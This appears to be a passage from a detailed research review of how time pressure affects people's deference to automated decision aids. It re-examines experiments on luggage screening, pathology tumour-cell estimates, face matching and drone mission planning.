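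Hurried people also did better where they expected to find a weapon. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in one quarter of the image. With ten seconds to search, people were equally accurate there and elsewhere, but with five seconds their accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher in that quarter. They seem to have prioritized the most promising area, much as Payne's students did with their gambles. At a real checkpoint, this would help most when weapons are hidden in the usual places.

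Time pressure also changed the mix of errors. Judging from the group averages, the miss rate rose from about 6% to 15%, while the false-alarm rate rose from about 14% to 18%. Misses went from less than a third of all errors to nearly half. Since a missed gun is usually much worse than a needless bag search, the average error became more serious.

This is a change in severity, but wrongly deferring to the aid can't explain much of it. The aid let through only 2 of 60 weapons, while people who had it still missed about 10% of them, so most of their misses must have been on bags the aid had correctly flagged. Following the aid more often would have prevented many of these misses but also caused more needless searches.

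### Why the two groups disagree

Rieger and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differ from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The Berlin aid was only moderately reliable, and the task was fairly easy. People were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%), so it was reasonable not to follow it too closely.

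*The Effects of Time Limitations on Target Identification* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) found that four seconds were enough for 36 expert image analysts to identify targets. The Berlin participants were novices and did noticeably worse with less time, but they may not have been rushed enough to give up searching, since they could still search a large part of a bag in five seconds. With much less time, they might have had little to go on except the aid.

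*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) gives some indirect evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely on automated aids. Sixty people saw luggage X-rays for between a quarter of a second and three seconds, with no aid, an aid that pointed to a location, or an aid that recommended a decision. If very short exposures make people lean on an aid, one that is right 90% of the time should help most at a quarter of a second. Liechty instead found that both aids improved sensitivity as exposure times got longer. This counts somewhat against the idea that tighter time limits are enough to produce reliance. However, Liechty measured sensitivity, response bias and response time, not how often people agreed with the aid.

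Reliability can't fully explain the difference either. One of the aids in the 2020 experiments was highly reliable, yet it did not reduce the performance loss from time pressure when its advice came first. But a highly reliable aid did help in a later study by Rieger and Manzey, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, in which people searched for letters in simulated medical images. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in another. In both, it reduced the sensitivity of people who worked alone, but not of people who had the aid. People searched less when they were rushed and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking thoroughly.

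Task difficulty is the explanation with the most direct support, because Tunstall and Rice varied it and found that rushing helped less when targets were easy. The important factor is probably how good people are compared with the aid. The luggage screeners in the 2021 experiment were about as accurate as their aid, and they saw their percentage of correct answers only after every 60 bags, so they had little chance to learn that following the aid would help. The students in Rice's two-session experiment had a better aid and found that complying with it helped.

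Even this explanation is incomplete. The hurried Berlin screeners had lower sensitivity than their aid, so ignoring it no longer made sense if they cared mainly about catching weapons. People may have judged the aid by its false alarms, which were eight times as common as its misses and easier to notice.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. When time pressure hurts performance without an aid but not with one, the aid must be contributing more to the final answers of people who are rushed. This pattern appeared in the medical search and in the luggage experiment that gave advice second. It fits Rice's finding quite well, but the two luggage experiments that gave advice first do not.

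The groups disagree more clearly about whether a rushed person with an aid can do better than an unhurried one. Rice's group found that rushed people did better when the aid was reliable, while Rieger and Manzey found no such gain in either of the 2020 experiments. An experiment that used the same images and the same aid, with time limits from half a second to ten seconds, could settle much of the disagreement. It would need to ask for a first answer on at least some images to measure how often people gave up a correct one.

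### When the aid is better than the overseer

In the 2020 luggage experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In the medical search, their sensitivity was always lower than the aid's, with or without time pressure. Rice and Keller's unhurried participants also did worse than their aid would have done alone. People overrule good advice as well as bad, and when the aid is much better than they are, most of the advice they overrule is good.

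Time pressure can then reduce total errors while making people accept more wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right on 950 of 1,000 images. An unhurried overseer overrules it 100 times, 20 of them rightly, which leaves 30 of the aid's errors and adds 80 new ones, for a total of 110. A hurried overseer overrules it only 20 times, 5 of them rightly, which leaves 45 of the aid's errors and adds 15 new ones, for a total of 60. The hurried overseer makes fewer errors overall but accepts 90% of the wrong advice, compared with 60% for the unhurried overseer.

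Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The hurried overseer accepts 15 more of the aid's mistakes but avoids 65 wrong corrections, so time pressure does more harm than good if accepting one of the aid's mistakes is more than about 4.3 times as harmful as making a wrong correction. This could easily be true in luggage screening if the aid's mistakes are missed weapons and the wrong corrections only lead to needless searches. If the aid mostly raises false alarms, as the one in the 2021 experiment did, overruling a correct warning is the more harmful mistake.

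Rice, Keller and colleagues suggest in their 2009 paper that time pressure could stop people from under-using highly reliable aids. Rieger and colleagues conclude that safety-critical work such as luggage screening should avoid time pressure. Rice's suggestion makes sense only if an organisation already knows that the aid is better than its staff at the cases in question. Such an organisation could instead ask for a second opinion whenever someone wants to overrule the aid. This would prevent many wrong overrides and still leave people enough time to notice the aid's serious mistakes.

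## Pathologists estimating tumour cells: the source of the severity finding

The finding that time pressure makes wrong deferrals larger but not more frequent comes from one online experiment, in which pathologists estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that were tumour cells. Because the estimate is a number from 0 to 100, a pathologist can move a little or a long way towards wrong advice, whereas a luggage screener can only stop a bag or let it pass. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported the finding in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, a short paper for a 2025 German conference on medical image processing. *Stuck on Suggestions*, from March 2026, extends the analysis of the same data.

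### Twenty images, estimated twice

Laboratories use the estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires about 25% tumour cells. If the pathologist's estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists usually estimate by eye, and they often disagree. They have to judge the number of tumour cells, not the area the cells cover, and some types of cell are much larger than others.

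The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one other pathology worker. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the tumour cells in 20 images without help, waited two weeks, and then estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction displayed. The AI was a working cell detector that the researchers had trained on one set of breast cancer images. Its predictions were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially too high or too low for the others. The screen also showed the tumour cell and the normal cell that the AI had identified most confidently, and participants could turn on coloured dots that marked every cell it had found.

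In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) put a ten-second countdown on half of the images in each round. They calculated that entering an estimate takes about seven seconds, but pilot testers found that too short, so they used the fastest tester's average time instead. After three-quarters of the countdown, the image and the AI's prediction both blurred, though participants could still answer after time ran out. Participants were therefore never left with only the prediction to look at, but a single percentage is much easier to remember than a field of cells.

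The countdown seems to have created only mild pressure. In estimates made without the AI, the average error rose from 13.55 percentage points without the countdown to 15.29 with it. The increase was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.045) but would not have been on a two-tailed one. Confidence in the aided estimates hardly changed, at 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
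|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI, in points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Wrong deferrals, of all aided estimates | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error among wrong deferrals (standard deviation) | 19.42 (17.37) | 27.79 (20.71) |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

To count wrong deferrals, the researchers treated an estimate or prediction as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. They found 19 wrong deferrals in each condition, or 6.8% of aided estimates, which is within the 6 to 11% range reported in earlier medical studies.

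The AI also led people to correct mistakes. Participants crossed the 25% line to agree with it 67 times; 29 of those changes were improvements and 38 were wrong deferrals. The AI still reduced the average error, because most of the improvement in a numerical estimate comes from changes that don't cross the line.

Rosbach and colleagues predicted that time pressure would increase both the frequency and the severity of wrong deferrals. They conclude that it did not increase the frequency but "appeared to" increase the severity. Their explanation is that people under time pressure rely on the AI to save mental effort, and so end up further from the truth when it is wrong. The rise in average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Among the wrong deferrals, they report in the conference paper, reliance was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

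### What 38 wrong deferrals can establish

The researchers did not test whether the severity gap could be due to chance, because there were too few wrong deferrals for their statistical tests. The rough check below uses their published figures, but the calculations are not theirs.

If each wrong deferral is an independent event, the standard error of the 8.4-point gap is √(17.37²/19 + 20.71²/19), or 6.2 points. The 95% interval is about −4 to 21 points, and the p-value is about 0.19. Time pressure could have made these errors much larger, had no effect, or made them slightly smaller.

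The true uncertainty is probably greater. The 38 wrong deferrals came from at most 28 people and 20 images, and an image could produce one only if the AI's prediction was on the wrong side of 25%. A few images could therefore account for most of the gap. For example, if a wrong deferral typically ended 10 points from the truth on one image and 50 points from it on another, having four of the 19 deferrals on the second image instead of the first would raise the average error by 8.4 points, even if nobody gave the advice more weight. The researchers varied which images had the countdown, so each condition covered all 20 images, but the 19 wrong deferrals in one condition may still have come from different images than the 19 in the other.

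A single answer can also shift the average noticeably. Errors in the experiment's aided estimates ranged up to 79 points, and replacing one 20-point error with a 79-point error would raise the average of 19 errors by 3.1 points.

The equal counts are not much firmer evidence. If we again treat events as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in frequency per aided estimate is about 4 percentage points either way. A 4-point rise from 6.8% would be a relative increase of about 60%, compared with the 43% rise in average error among wrong deferrals. Since expected harm depends on frequency multiplied by severity, the experiment can't rule out an increase in frequency that would matter more than the reported increase in severity.

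A study would need about 82 wrong deferrals per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a severity gap of this size. If wrong deferrals occurred at the same rate, that would take about 1,200 aided estimates per condition, or 120 pathologists with ten images each. Detecting a rise in the frequency of wrong deferrals from 7% to 10% would take about 1,350 estimates per condition. These figures also assume that the estimates are independent, so a study that showed everyone the same few images would probably need more.

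One calculation does support the researchers' interpretation. Excluding wrong deferrals, the remaining 261 aided estimates in each condition had an average error of 11.2 points without the countdown and 11.1 with it. The average error was therefore larger with the countdown only among wrong deferrals. Rosbach and colleagues similarly argue that the larger errors go beyond the general effect of having less time. If people had simply become careless, we would expect the other estimates to get worse too. But a few extreme answers that happened to fall in the countdown condition would produce the same pattern.

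### How a threshold can hide deference

Whether an estimate crosses 25% is a crude measure of deference, because it doesn't show how far the estimate moved towards the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues estimated the average weight of the AI's prediction at 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 20%, a pathologist first estimates 18%, and the AI predicts 60%. A weight of 0.41 gives a final estimate of 35.2%, and 0.48 gives 38.2%. Both are over 25%, so each counts as one wrong deferral, although the second is further from the truth.

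Now suppose the AI predicts 34% instead. The same weights give estimates of 24.6% without time pressure and 25.7% with it, and only the second counts as a wrong deferral. Time pressure has changed the estimate by about one point, but the frequency of wrong deferrals has gone from zero to one.

The threshold also distorts the severity figure. If one pathologist gets the prediction of 60 and another gets 34, the unhurried pair produces one wrong deferral with an error of 15.2 points. The hurried pair produces two, with errors of 18.2 and 5.7, so the average error falls to 11.9. Both hurried pathologists gave more weight to bad advice and ended up further from the truth, but the experiment's measures would show wrong deferrals becoming more frequent and less severe. The reverse could also happen if mild cases dropped out of the count and left a higher average.

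The count leaves out many harmful changes to estimates. If the true value is 30% and wrong advice moves someone from 32% to 70%, both estimates are above the 25% threshold, so the second still counts as correct. Analysing every case where the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the pathologist's first estimate would use much more of the data and would not depend on the threshold.

A larger error in percentage points also isn't clearly worse for the patient. If a laboratory only wants to know whether a sample has enough tumour cells for sequencing, estimates of 35% and 38% have the same consequence. The difference matters when doctors use the number itself, for instance to interpret the number of copies of a gene in a tumour. Overestimating usually does more harm than underestimating, because it can lead doctors to trust a negative result from a sample with too few tumour cells to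 test. The published averages combine errors in both directions, so they measure the size of the errors but not the harm to patients.

### Whether greater reliance explains the larger errors

Greater reliance on the AI would make wrong deferrals more severe, but the increase in this experiment is too small to explain the whole gap. If every hurried pathologist gave the AI 0.07 more weight, its prediction would have to be 120 points from the pathologist's first estimate to add 8.4 points to the error, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. At a more plausible distance of 40 points, the extra weight would add only 2.8 points.

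Less accurate first estimates could explain a little more of the gap. The countdown increased the average unaided error by 1.7 points, and a pathologist who gives the first estimate half the weight would carry about 0.9 of those points into the final answer. That still leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. The rest could be due to chance, a different mix of images, or a much larger increase in reliance on the advice for a few images.

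The increase in reliance is less certain than its p-value suggests. The researchers used the reliance score that ignores direction, and assumed that the AI caused the whole difference between a person's two estimates. But the estimates were two weeks apart, and people don't give exactly the same answer twice. Suppose a pathologist first says 40%, then ignores the AI's prediction of 50% and says 46%. The second estimate is 6 points from the first and 4 points from the AI's, so the reliance score is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6.

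A worse first estimate can also raise the score. If the AI predicts 60% and the final answer is 50%, a first estimate of 40% gives a reliance of 0.5, while a first estimate of 35% gives 0.6. This matters because the countdown appears to have applied to the same images in both rounds, as each pathologist began both rounds with the same set of images and the same timing condition. The experiment therefore compared two rushed estimates with two unhurried ones, and could not isolate the effect of time pressure on someone reviewing advice after a careful first judgement.

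The weights of 0.41 and 0.48 have a similar problem. They come from a regression that predicts each aided estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues take the positive weight on the AI's prediction as evidence of anchoring, which is being influenced too much by a number one has just seen. Under time pressure, the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, while the weight on the AI's prediction rose.

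But the AI's prediction would have a positive weight even if no pathologist had seen it. The AI and the pathologist both estimate the same true percentage, so their answers tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the first estimates, the AI's predictions and a second round of unaided estimates all have independent errors with a standard deviation of 17. The regression would then give the AI a weight of 0.41. If time pressure increased the standard deviation of the first estimates' errors to 19, the AI's weight would rise to 0.44, because the first estimates would be less informative about the true percentages.

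This example is artificial, and its match with the published 0.41 is a coincidence. A pathologist who overestimates an image once will probably overestimate it again, which would put more of the weight on the first estimate and less on the AI. Participants probably did use the AI, since their average error fell when they had it, although seeing the images a second time may have helped. Still, the example shows that neither the weight nor its increase under time pressure is a measure of anchoring alone.

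An appendix to the March 2026 paper provides better evidence. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this difference would appear even without any influence from the AI, because a reasonably accurate second estimate will be closer to whichever earlier number was better. But a second unaided estimate should follow the worse number only weakly, so a weight of 0.30 on bad advice is harder to explain without the AI's influence. The appendix does not separate hurried estimates from unhurried ones.

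Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15 years. The most experienced group therefore scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, three times the effect of the countdown. More experienced pathologists may have more confidence in their own judgement, but they may also give more consistent answers, which would lower the reliance score too.

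### The missing denominator and the missing control

The 7% rate is the number of wrong deferrals divided by all aided estimates, including those where a wrong deferral was impossible because the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start. The papers do not report how many estimates left room for a wrong deferral. If there were 50 in each condition, participants gave up a correct answer in 38% of them. If there were 100, they did so in 19%.

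The countdown may also have reduced the number of opportunities for wrong deferral. Rushed first estimates were less accurate on average, so fewer of them may have been on the right side of 25%. If there were 50 opportunities without the countdown and 42 with it, 19 wrong deferrals in each condition would mean that the rate per opportunity rose from 38% to 45%, even though the rate per decision stayed the same.

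*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. Eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. In a group of 120 diagnoses where the AI's prediction was wrong, the pathologist's final answer matched it 93 times, which is 77.5% of the group but 1.8% of all aided diagnoses.

Anyone could work out the missing rate for the tumour cell experiment from the researchers' public repository, which contains the anonymised data, a table describing the images and the analysis code. It should also be possible to see which images produced the wrong deferrals, and whether the severity gap remains when hurried and unhurried answers to the same image are compared.

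A harder problem to fix is that nobody estimated the tumour cells in the images a second time without the AI. A pathologist who says 22% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. If the true value is 20% and the AI predicted 35%, that change counts as a wrong deferral even if the pathologist ignored the AI. Such changes are probably more common on difficult images, which may also be the ones the AI gets wrong. Time pressure could also make the changes larger, which would look like an increase in severity.

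The existing data allow a partial check. If the first estimate and the AI's prediction were both correct but the final estimate was wrong, deference to the AI cannot explain the error, so counting these cases would give some idea of how often correct estimates become wrong for other reasons. The result would probably be an underestimate, because the AI's correct prediction would have kept some pathologists from abandoning a correct estimate and because these images may have been easier.

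Another solution is to show the advice immediately after the first estimate, which leaves less time for answers to drift. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 mammography experiment that did this in one phase. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists, then measured how often they revised a correct first reading towards a wrong recommendation. A version with a countdown only on the second answer would come much closer to isolating the effect of time pressure on deference. But people who have just committed to an answer may defend it more strongly than they would in ordinary work.

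Even a better experiment with a countdown on each image would not reproduce the pressure of a busy laboratory. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure because they have many samples to get through. A countdown on every image prevents them from taking extra time over a prediction that looks wrong, so the experiment may exaggerate how much time pressure worsens the most serious errors. But each round had only 20 images, and a full day of work could make pathologists more tired and less careful.

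### When the AI repeats the pathologist's mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* uses the same experiment to test for a different kind of mistake, confirmation bias, in which pathologists accept wrong advice more readily when it resembles their own wrong estimate. For this analysis, an estimate was wrong if it missed the true value by more than five points, which is much stricter than the 25% threshold. Only 203 of the 560 aided estimates were within five points.

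The researchers looked at cases where both the first and final estimates were wrong. When the AI's prediction was wrong in the same direction and within 15 points of the first estimate, its weight in the final answer was 0.60. When the prediction was more than 15 points away, its weight was 0.43. People were more confident when the AI's prediction was close to their first estimate (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24 when it was further away). The weight of 0.60 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.93, because a regression can't easily separate the influence of two numbers that are nearly the same.

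These mistakes are not wrong deferrals under the five-point rule, because the pathologist had no correct judgement to give up. But an AI that makes a pathologist more confident in a bad estimate can still do harm, for example by discouraging them from asking a colleague. A laboratory that recorded only the cases where pathologists changed their minds would miss this harm.

The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that time pressure weakened it because a coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56. This coefficient measures how much of the distance between the first estimate and the AI's prediction remained in the final answer. Someone who gives all advice a weight of 0.35 leaves 65% of that distance, however close the advice was to the first estimate, and someone who gives it a weight of 0.44 leaves 56%. The fall could therefore be the same increase in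 reliance as before, measured in another way. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient cannot establish confirmation bias by itself, and suggest that automation bias may have overshadowed confirmation bias under time pressure.

Comparing reliance on close and distant advice separately for hurried and unhurried estimates would have been more informative. If hurried people become less suspicious of predictions far from their own estimate, the extra reliance will do the most damage where the AI can mislead them most. Raising the weight from 0.40 to 0.54 on advice 60 points away adds 8.4 points to the final estimate, as much as the whole severity gap. I find this the most plausible explanation for why time pressure increases severity so much while average reliance rises so little, but the papers do not test it.

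### How the finding changed in the trade press

*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), an article in the magazine *The Pathologist*, presents the experiment as the clearest evidence of automation bias in computational pathology. Sebastian Casu is chief medical officer of a company that develops AI software for pathology. The article correctly reports that the AI improved average performance and that time pressure did not significantly increase the number of wrong deferrals. But it describes the 7% as the share of initially correct answers that pathologists abandoned because of wrong AI advice.

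That changes the denominator and, read literally, implies that pathologists who were right at first resisted wrong advice 93% of the time. The experiment's 7% is a share of all aided estimates, so the rate among cases where a correct first estimate was followed by wrong advice must be higher, unless every case was like that. The article was intended to warn pathologists about automation bias, but it probably makes them look much better at resisting it than they were. The mistake is easy to make because the papers' abstracts put the 7% beside the phrase about overturning correct assessments without giving the denominator.

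The article also says that the 7% represents "real patients receiving wrong answers". The participants were estimating tumour cells in images from public research datasets in an online experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

The severity finding also came to be stated more confidently. Casu first writes that time pressure "did appear to" increase severity, but then says that when hurried pathologists made an error, "they made a bigger one". In a summary published with the article, The Pathologist states without qualification that time pressure worsened the severity of errors. Neither account mentions that the comparison rests on 19 wrong deferrals in each condition. A laboratory relying on these accounts could assume that hurried staff don't give in to wrong advice more often, and decide to watch only for unusually large errors.

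## Face matching and drone missions: yes-or-no advice under a time limit

Each pathologist's two estimates were two weeks apart, so some of the changes between them may have been unrelated to the AI. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a second answer right after the first. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, so those whose first answer was correct could only keep it or switch to the wrong one.

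Passport officers decide all day whether a traveler's face matches a passport photo, and some have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. On standard tests, people misjudge 20 to 30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces even when the photographs are good, and officers with years of experience can be no better than novices. Facial recognition software is usually more accurate, but it also makes mistakes, which the officer is supposed to catch.

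### Two, five or ten seconds to compare two faces

The researchers recruited 129 US residents online, and each judged 78 pairs of faces. Participants saw a third of the pairs for two seconds each, a third for five seconds and a third for ten. The faces then disappeared, but participants could take as long as they liked to answer. They chose "same" or "different" and said whether the answer was definite, probable or a guess. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again without seeing the faces, so they could check the system's answer only against their memory. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

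Without a time limit, people usually take five or six seconds to compare a pair of faces, so two seconds was a tight limit, five was close to normal and ten was generous. The figures below for first answers are calculated from Hua and colleagues' published averages.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Decisions changed | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
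|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

The system helped people most when they had the least time, although in every condition they did worse than the system would have done alone. When people changed a decision, they nearly always changed it to match the system (about 1,650 of 1,660 changes).

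People changed their decisions significantly more often with two seconds than with ten. Their hurried first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right. As Hua and colleagues point out, the extra changes therefore don't show that people had become more willing to defer. A rough calculation from their averages suggests that participants disagreed with the system on about 36% of pairs after two seconds and 32% after ten. They changed their decision in about half of those disagreements after two seconds and 46% after ten. On these figures, at least half of the extra changes came from more frequent disagreement.

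### The test that found no increase in accepted errors

Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors when they had less time to look. On the pairs that the system got wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers at all three viewing times, but the drop did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = 0.29). The researchers warn that they may have found no significant difference because the system made only two errors in each condition.

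The relative fall in accuracy is more informative, because it approximates the rate of wrong deferrals per opportunity. If 45 of 100 first answers on these pairs are right and 25 final answers are, people have given up 20 of their 45 correct answers, or 44.4%. The rate is approximate because someone who was wrong at first might switch to the right answer and cancel out a wrong deferral in the totals. That can't have happened often, since participants hardly ever moved away from the system's verdict.

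By this measure, participants gave up about 44% of their correct answers after two seconds and 31% after ten. The planned test could easily have missed this difference because it compared falls in accuracy in percentage points. Those falls measure wrong deferrals per system error, and hurried participants probably had fewer correct answers to lose. For example, if 40% of first answers on these pairs were right after two seconds and 50% after ten, accuracy would fall by about 18 and 16 points. Those falls differ by only 2 points, while the shares of correct answers given up differ by 13.

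The weight the 13-point gap deserves depends on how many opportunities there were to defer wrongly. The published confidence data show 138 wrong deferrals in the whole experiment, or 1.4% of all decisions. Together with the relative falls, this implies roughly 345 opportunities, or 115 per condition. If these were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 26 points, just excluding zero.

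The real uncertainty is larger, because the same people contributed several answers, all the opportunities came from six pairs of faces, and nobody had planned this comparison in advance. Also, if time pressure causes wrong deferrals, the rate after five seconds should fall between the other two, but it was as high as the rate after two. This may be because the researchers placed the system's errors on pairs that were hardest for the real software to classify, and people may need more than five seconds for those. It may also be chance. On balance, the results suggest that wrong deferrals are more frequent under time pressure, but they don't establish it. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 200 independent opportunities per condition.

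Hua and colleagues had preregistered and run an earlier version of the experiment with easier faces, and its results weaken the case a little. They followed the predicted pattern but were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspect that participants' first answers were too accurate for the system to help much. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure* (2023), an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, used the same easier test with 56 students, who got 84.5% of their first answers right. The students changed 8.2% of their decisions after two seconds, 6.7% after five and 7.1% after ten, and these differences were not significant either.

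Participants' high accuracy is a good explanation for why the system's help didn't grow under time pressure. It doesn't explain well why no increase in accepted errors was found, because people who are usually right have more correct answers that wrong advice could lead them to change.

### From time pressure to doubt, and from doubt to deference

When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer on 33% of their guesses, 15% of their probable answers and 6.7% of their definite ones. This suggests that time pressure leads to wrong deferrals because a short look leaves people unsure, which makes them more likely to defer. People needn't be careless for this to happen, since first answers they marked as guesses were right only 57% of the time and it made sense to prefer a system that was right 92% of the time.

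The percentages understate how often people switched to the system's answer, because they include cases where the first answer already matched the system's mistake. If half of the guesses on these pairs were right, participants gave up about two-thirds of their correct guesses. The figures are more certain for cases where the system was right. When it contradicted them in those cases, participants switched on 64% to 73% of guesses and 24% to 31% of definite answers. They were therefore more than twice as likely to defer to correct advice when they were unsure.

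The link between time pressure and lower confidence is less certain. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answering clinical questions were 46% more confident under low time pressure than under high. But in the face-matching experiment, confidence was much the same at all three viewing times, and the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study were about as confident with the countdown as without it.

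Doubt can thus explain which answers people gave up in the face-matching experiment, but probably not why hurried people gave up more of them. Participants who had only two seconds were less accurate but not much less confident. That misplaced confidence should make people keep their first answers, whether right or wrong. The clinical task may have differed because people who have to stop searching for an answer know they haven't finished, while a glance at two faces can leave an impression that feels complete.

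A test without time pressure in the Adelaide thesis gives no sign that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice prevents wrong deferrals. Committing first might help people resist the advice if doubt leads to deference, but on pairs that the system got wrong, the final answers of 74 people who did so were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for 74 people who saw the verdict and the faces together.

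### Accepting or rejecting a plan in twelve seconds

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe a nearly identical task. A map shows two aerial, ground or surface vehicles that differ in how soon they would arrive, how easily others could spot them and how much fuel they would use. The importance of each quality varies by mission, and conditions such as rain can change a vehicle's scores. A decision aid recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other. With a limit of 25 seconds, students took between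 11 and 12 seconds on average to make a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have cut many of their decisions short.

People use advice less accurately when they accept more wrong recommendations or reject more right ones. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the aid's errors with the 12-second limit, so at least part of the loss in accuracy came from accepting wrong advice. Deferring was not necessarily unreasonable, since some participants may have been unable to work out the better vehicle themselves in 12 seconds.

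Time pressure can also make people worse both at taking good advice and at resisting bad advice. It lowered scores for both in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). The participants seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers suggest that stressed participants relied more on the AI, but heavier reliance alone should have raised the score for taking good advice.

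### Why seeing the system's reasoning was not enough

Tatasciore and Loft also tested whether showing participants the reasoning behind the advice, known as transparency, would protect them from time pressure. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit.

The display's design helps explain this. In the version that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe, higher transparency adds bar charts showing how the aid scored each vehicle and which conditions it took into account. The aid puts a green border around the vehicle it considers better on each quality. When it is wrong, it has overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. To find the mistake, a person has to notice, for example, that a rain symbol on the vehicle's route is missing from the chart, or compare a number on the chart with one on the map. This takes time, but a person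 can quickly see that the green borders support the recommendation.

The results with a 25-second limit fit this explanation. Higher transparency raised acceptance of right advice from about 86% to 91%, but raised rejection of wrong advice only from 72% to 73%. Over 100 missions with 75 right recommendations, people would reject about four fewer of the right ones but still accept about seven of the 25 wrong ones. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six experiments with this kind of task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, transparency again made people accept more right advice and agree with the aid more in general, but did not help them reject wrong advice. Transparency mainly corrects excessive distrust, so it can't do much for an overseer who is missing the aid's mistakes.

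People also differ in how much of the extra information they can use. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let participants choose how much of the reasoning to see, participants asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), telling people whose trust in the aid was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully did not make their use of the advice more accurate. None of these three studies tested a shorter time limit, but a display that already demands too much attention from some people is unlikely to be easier to use in half the time.

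A shorter cue might suit hurried people better. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had the aid label its advice "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", after explaining that these meant 60% and 90%. Participants rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and 64% of those labelled "highly confident". They also spent nearly two seconds longer on correct decisions when the label was lower. But they rejected more good advice with the lower label too, so the labels brought no overall gain. Under a tight limit, labels could still help people decide where to spend their time, but people would also accept more of the wrong advice labelled "highly confident". The researchers suggest testing the labels on people who are also doing a second task.

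### What a worse mistake would look like

Neither Hua and colleagues nor Tatasciore and Loft measured severity. Both scored decisions only as right or wrong.

In face matching, the harm depends partly on the kind of mistake. Wrongly deciding that two photographs show the same person can let an impostor through a border or lead the police to arrest an innocent person. The opposite mistake may only delay an honest traveller. Each of Hua's conditions included one system error of each kind, which is too few to show whether time pressure changed the mix of mistakes people made. In the Adelaide thesis, less viewing time made students less accurate overall at recognising that two faces belonged to different people, but not at recognising the same person twice. At passport control, that would mean more missed impostors. The students' errors were not necessarily wrong deferrals, since hurried people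 can miss an impostor without being misled by the system.

Changes in confidence are another measure of severity, because an officer who is unsure may call a colleague instead of waving the traveller through. When the system was wrong in the thesis experiment, the students moved towards its verdict after 43% of their definite first answers. Some of these shifts were only from "definitely different" to "probably different", which a count of reversed decisions would miss. Comparing these smaller shifts across viewing times would show whether hurried people move further towards wrong advice without reversing their decision. In the thesis, shifts in confidence were fairly consistent across the three viewing times.

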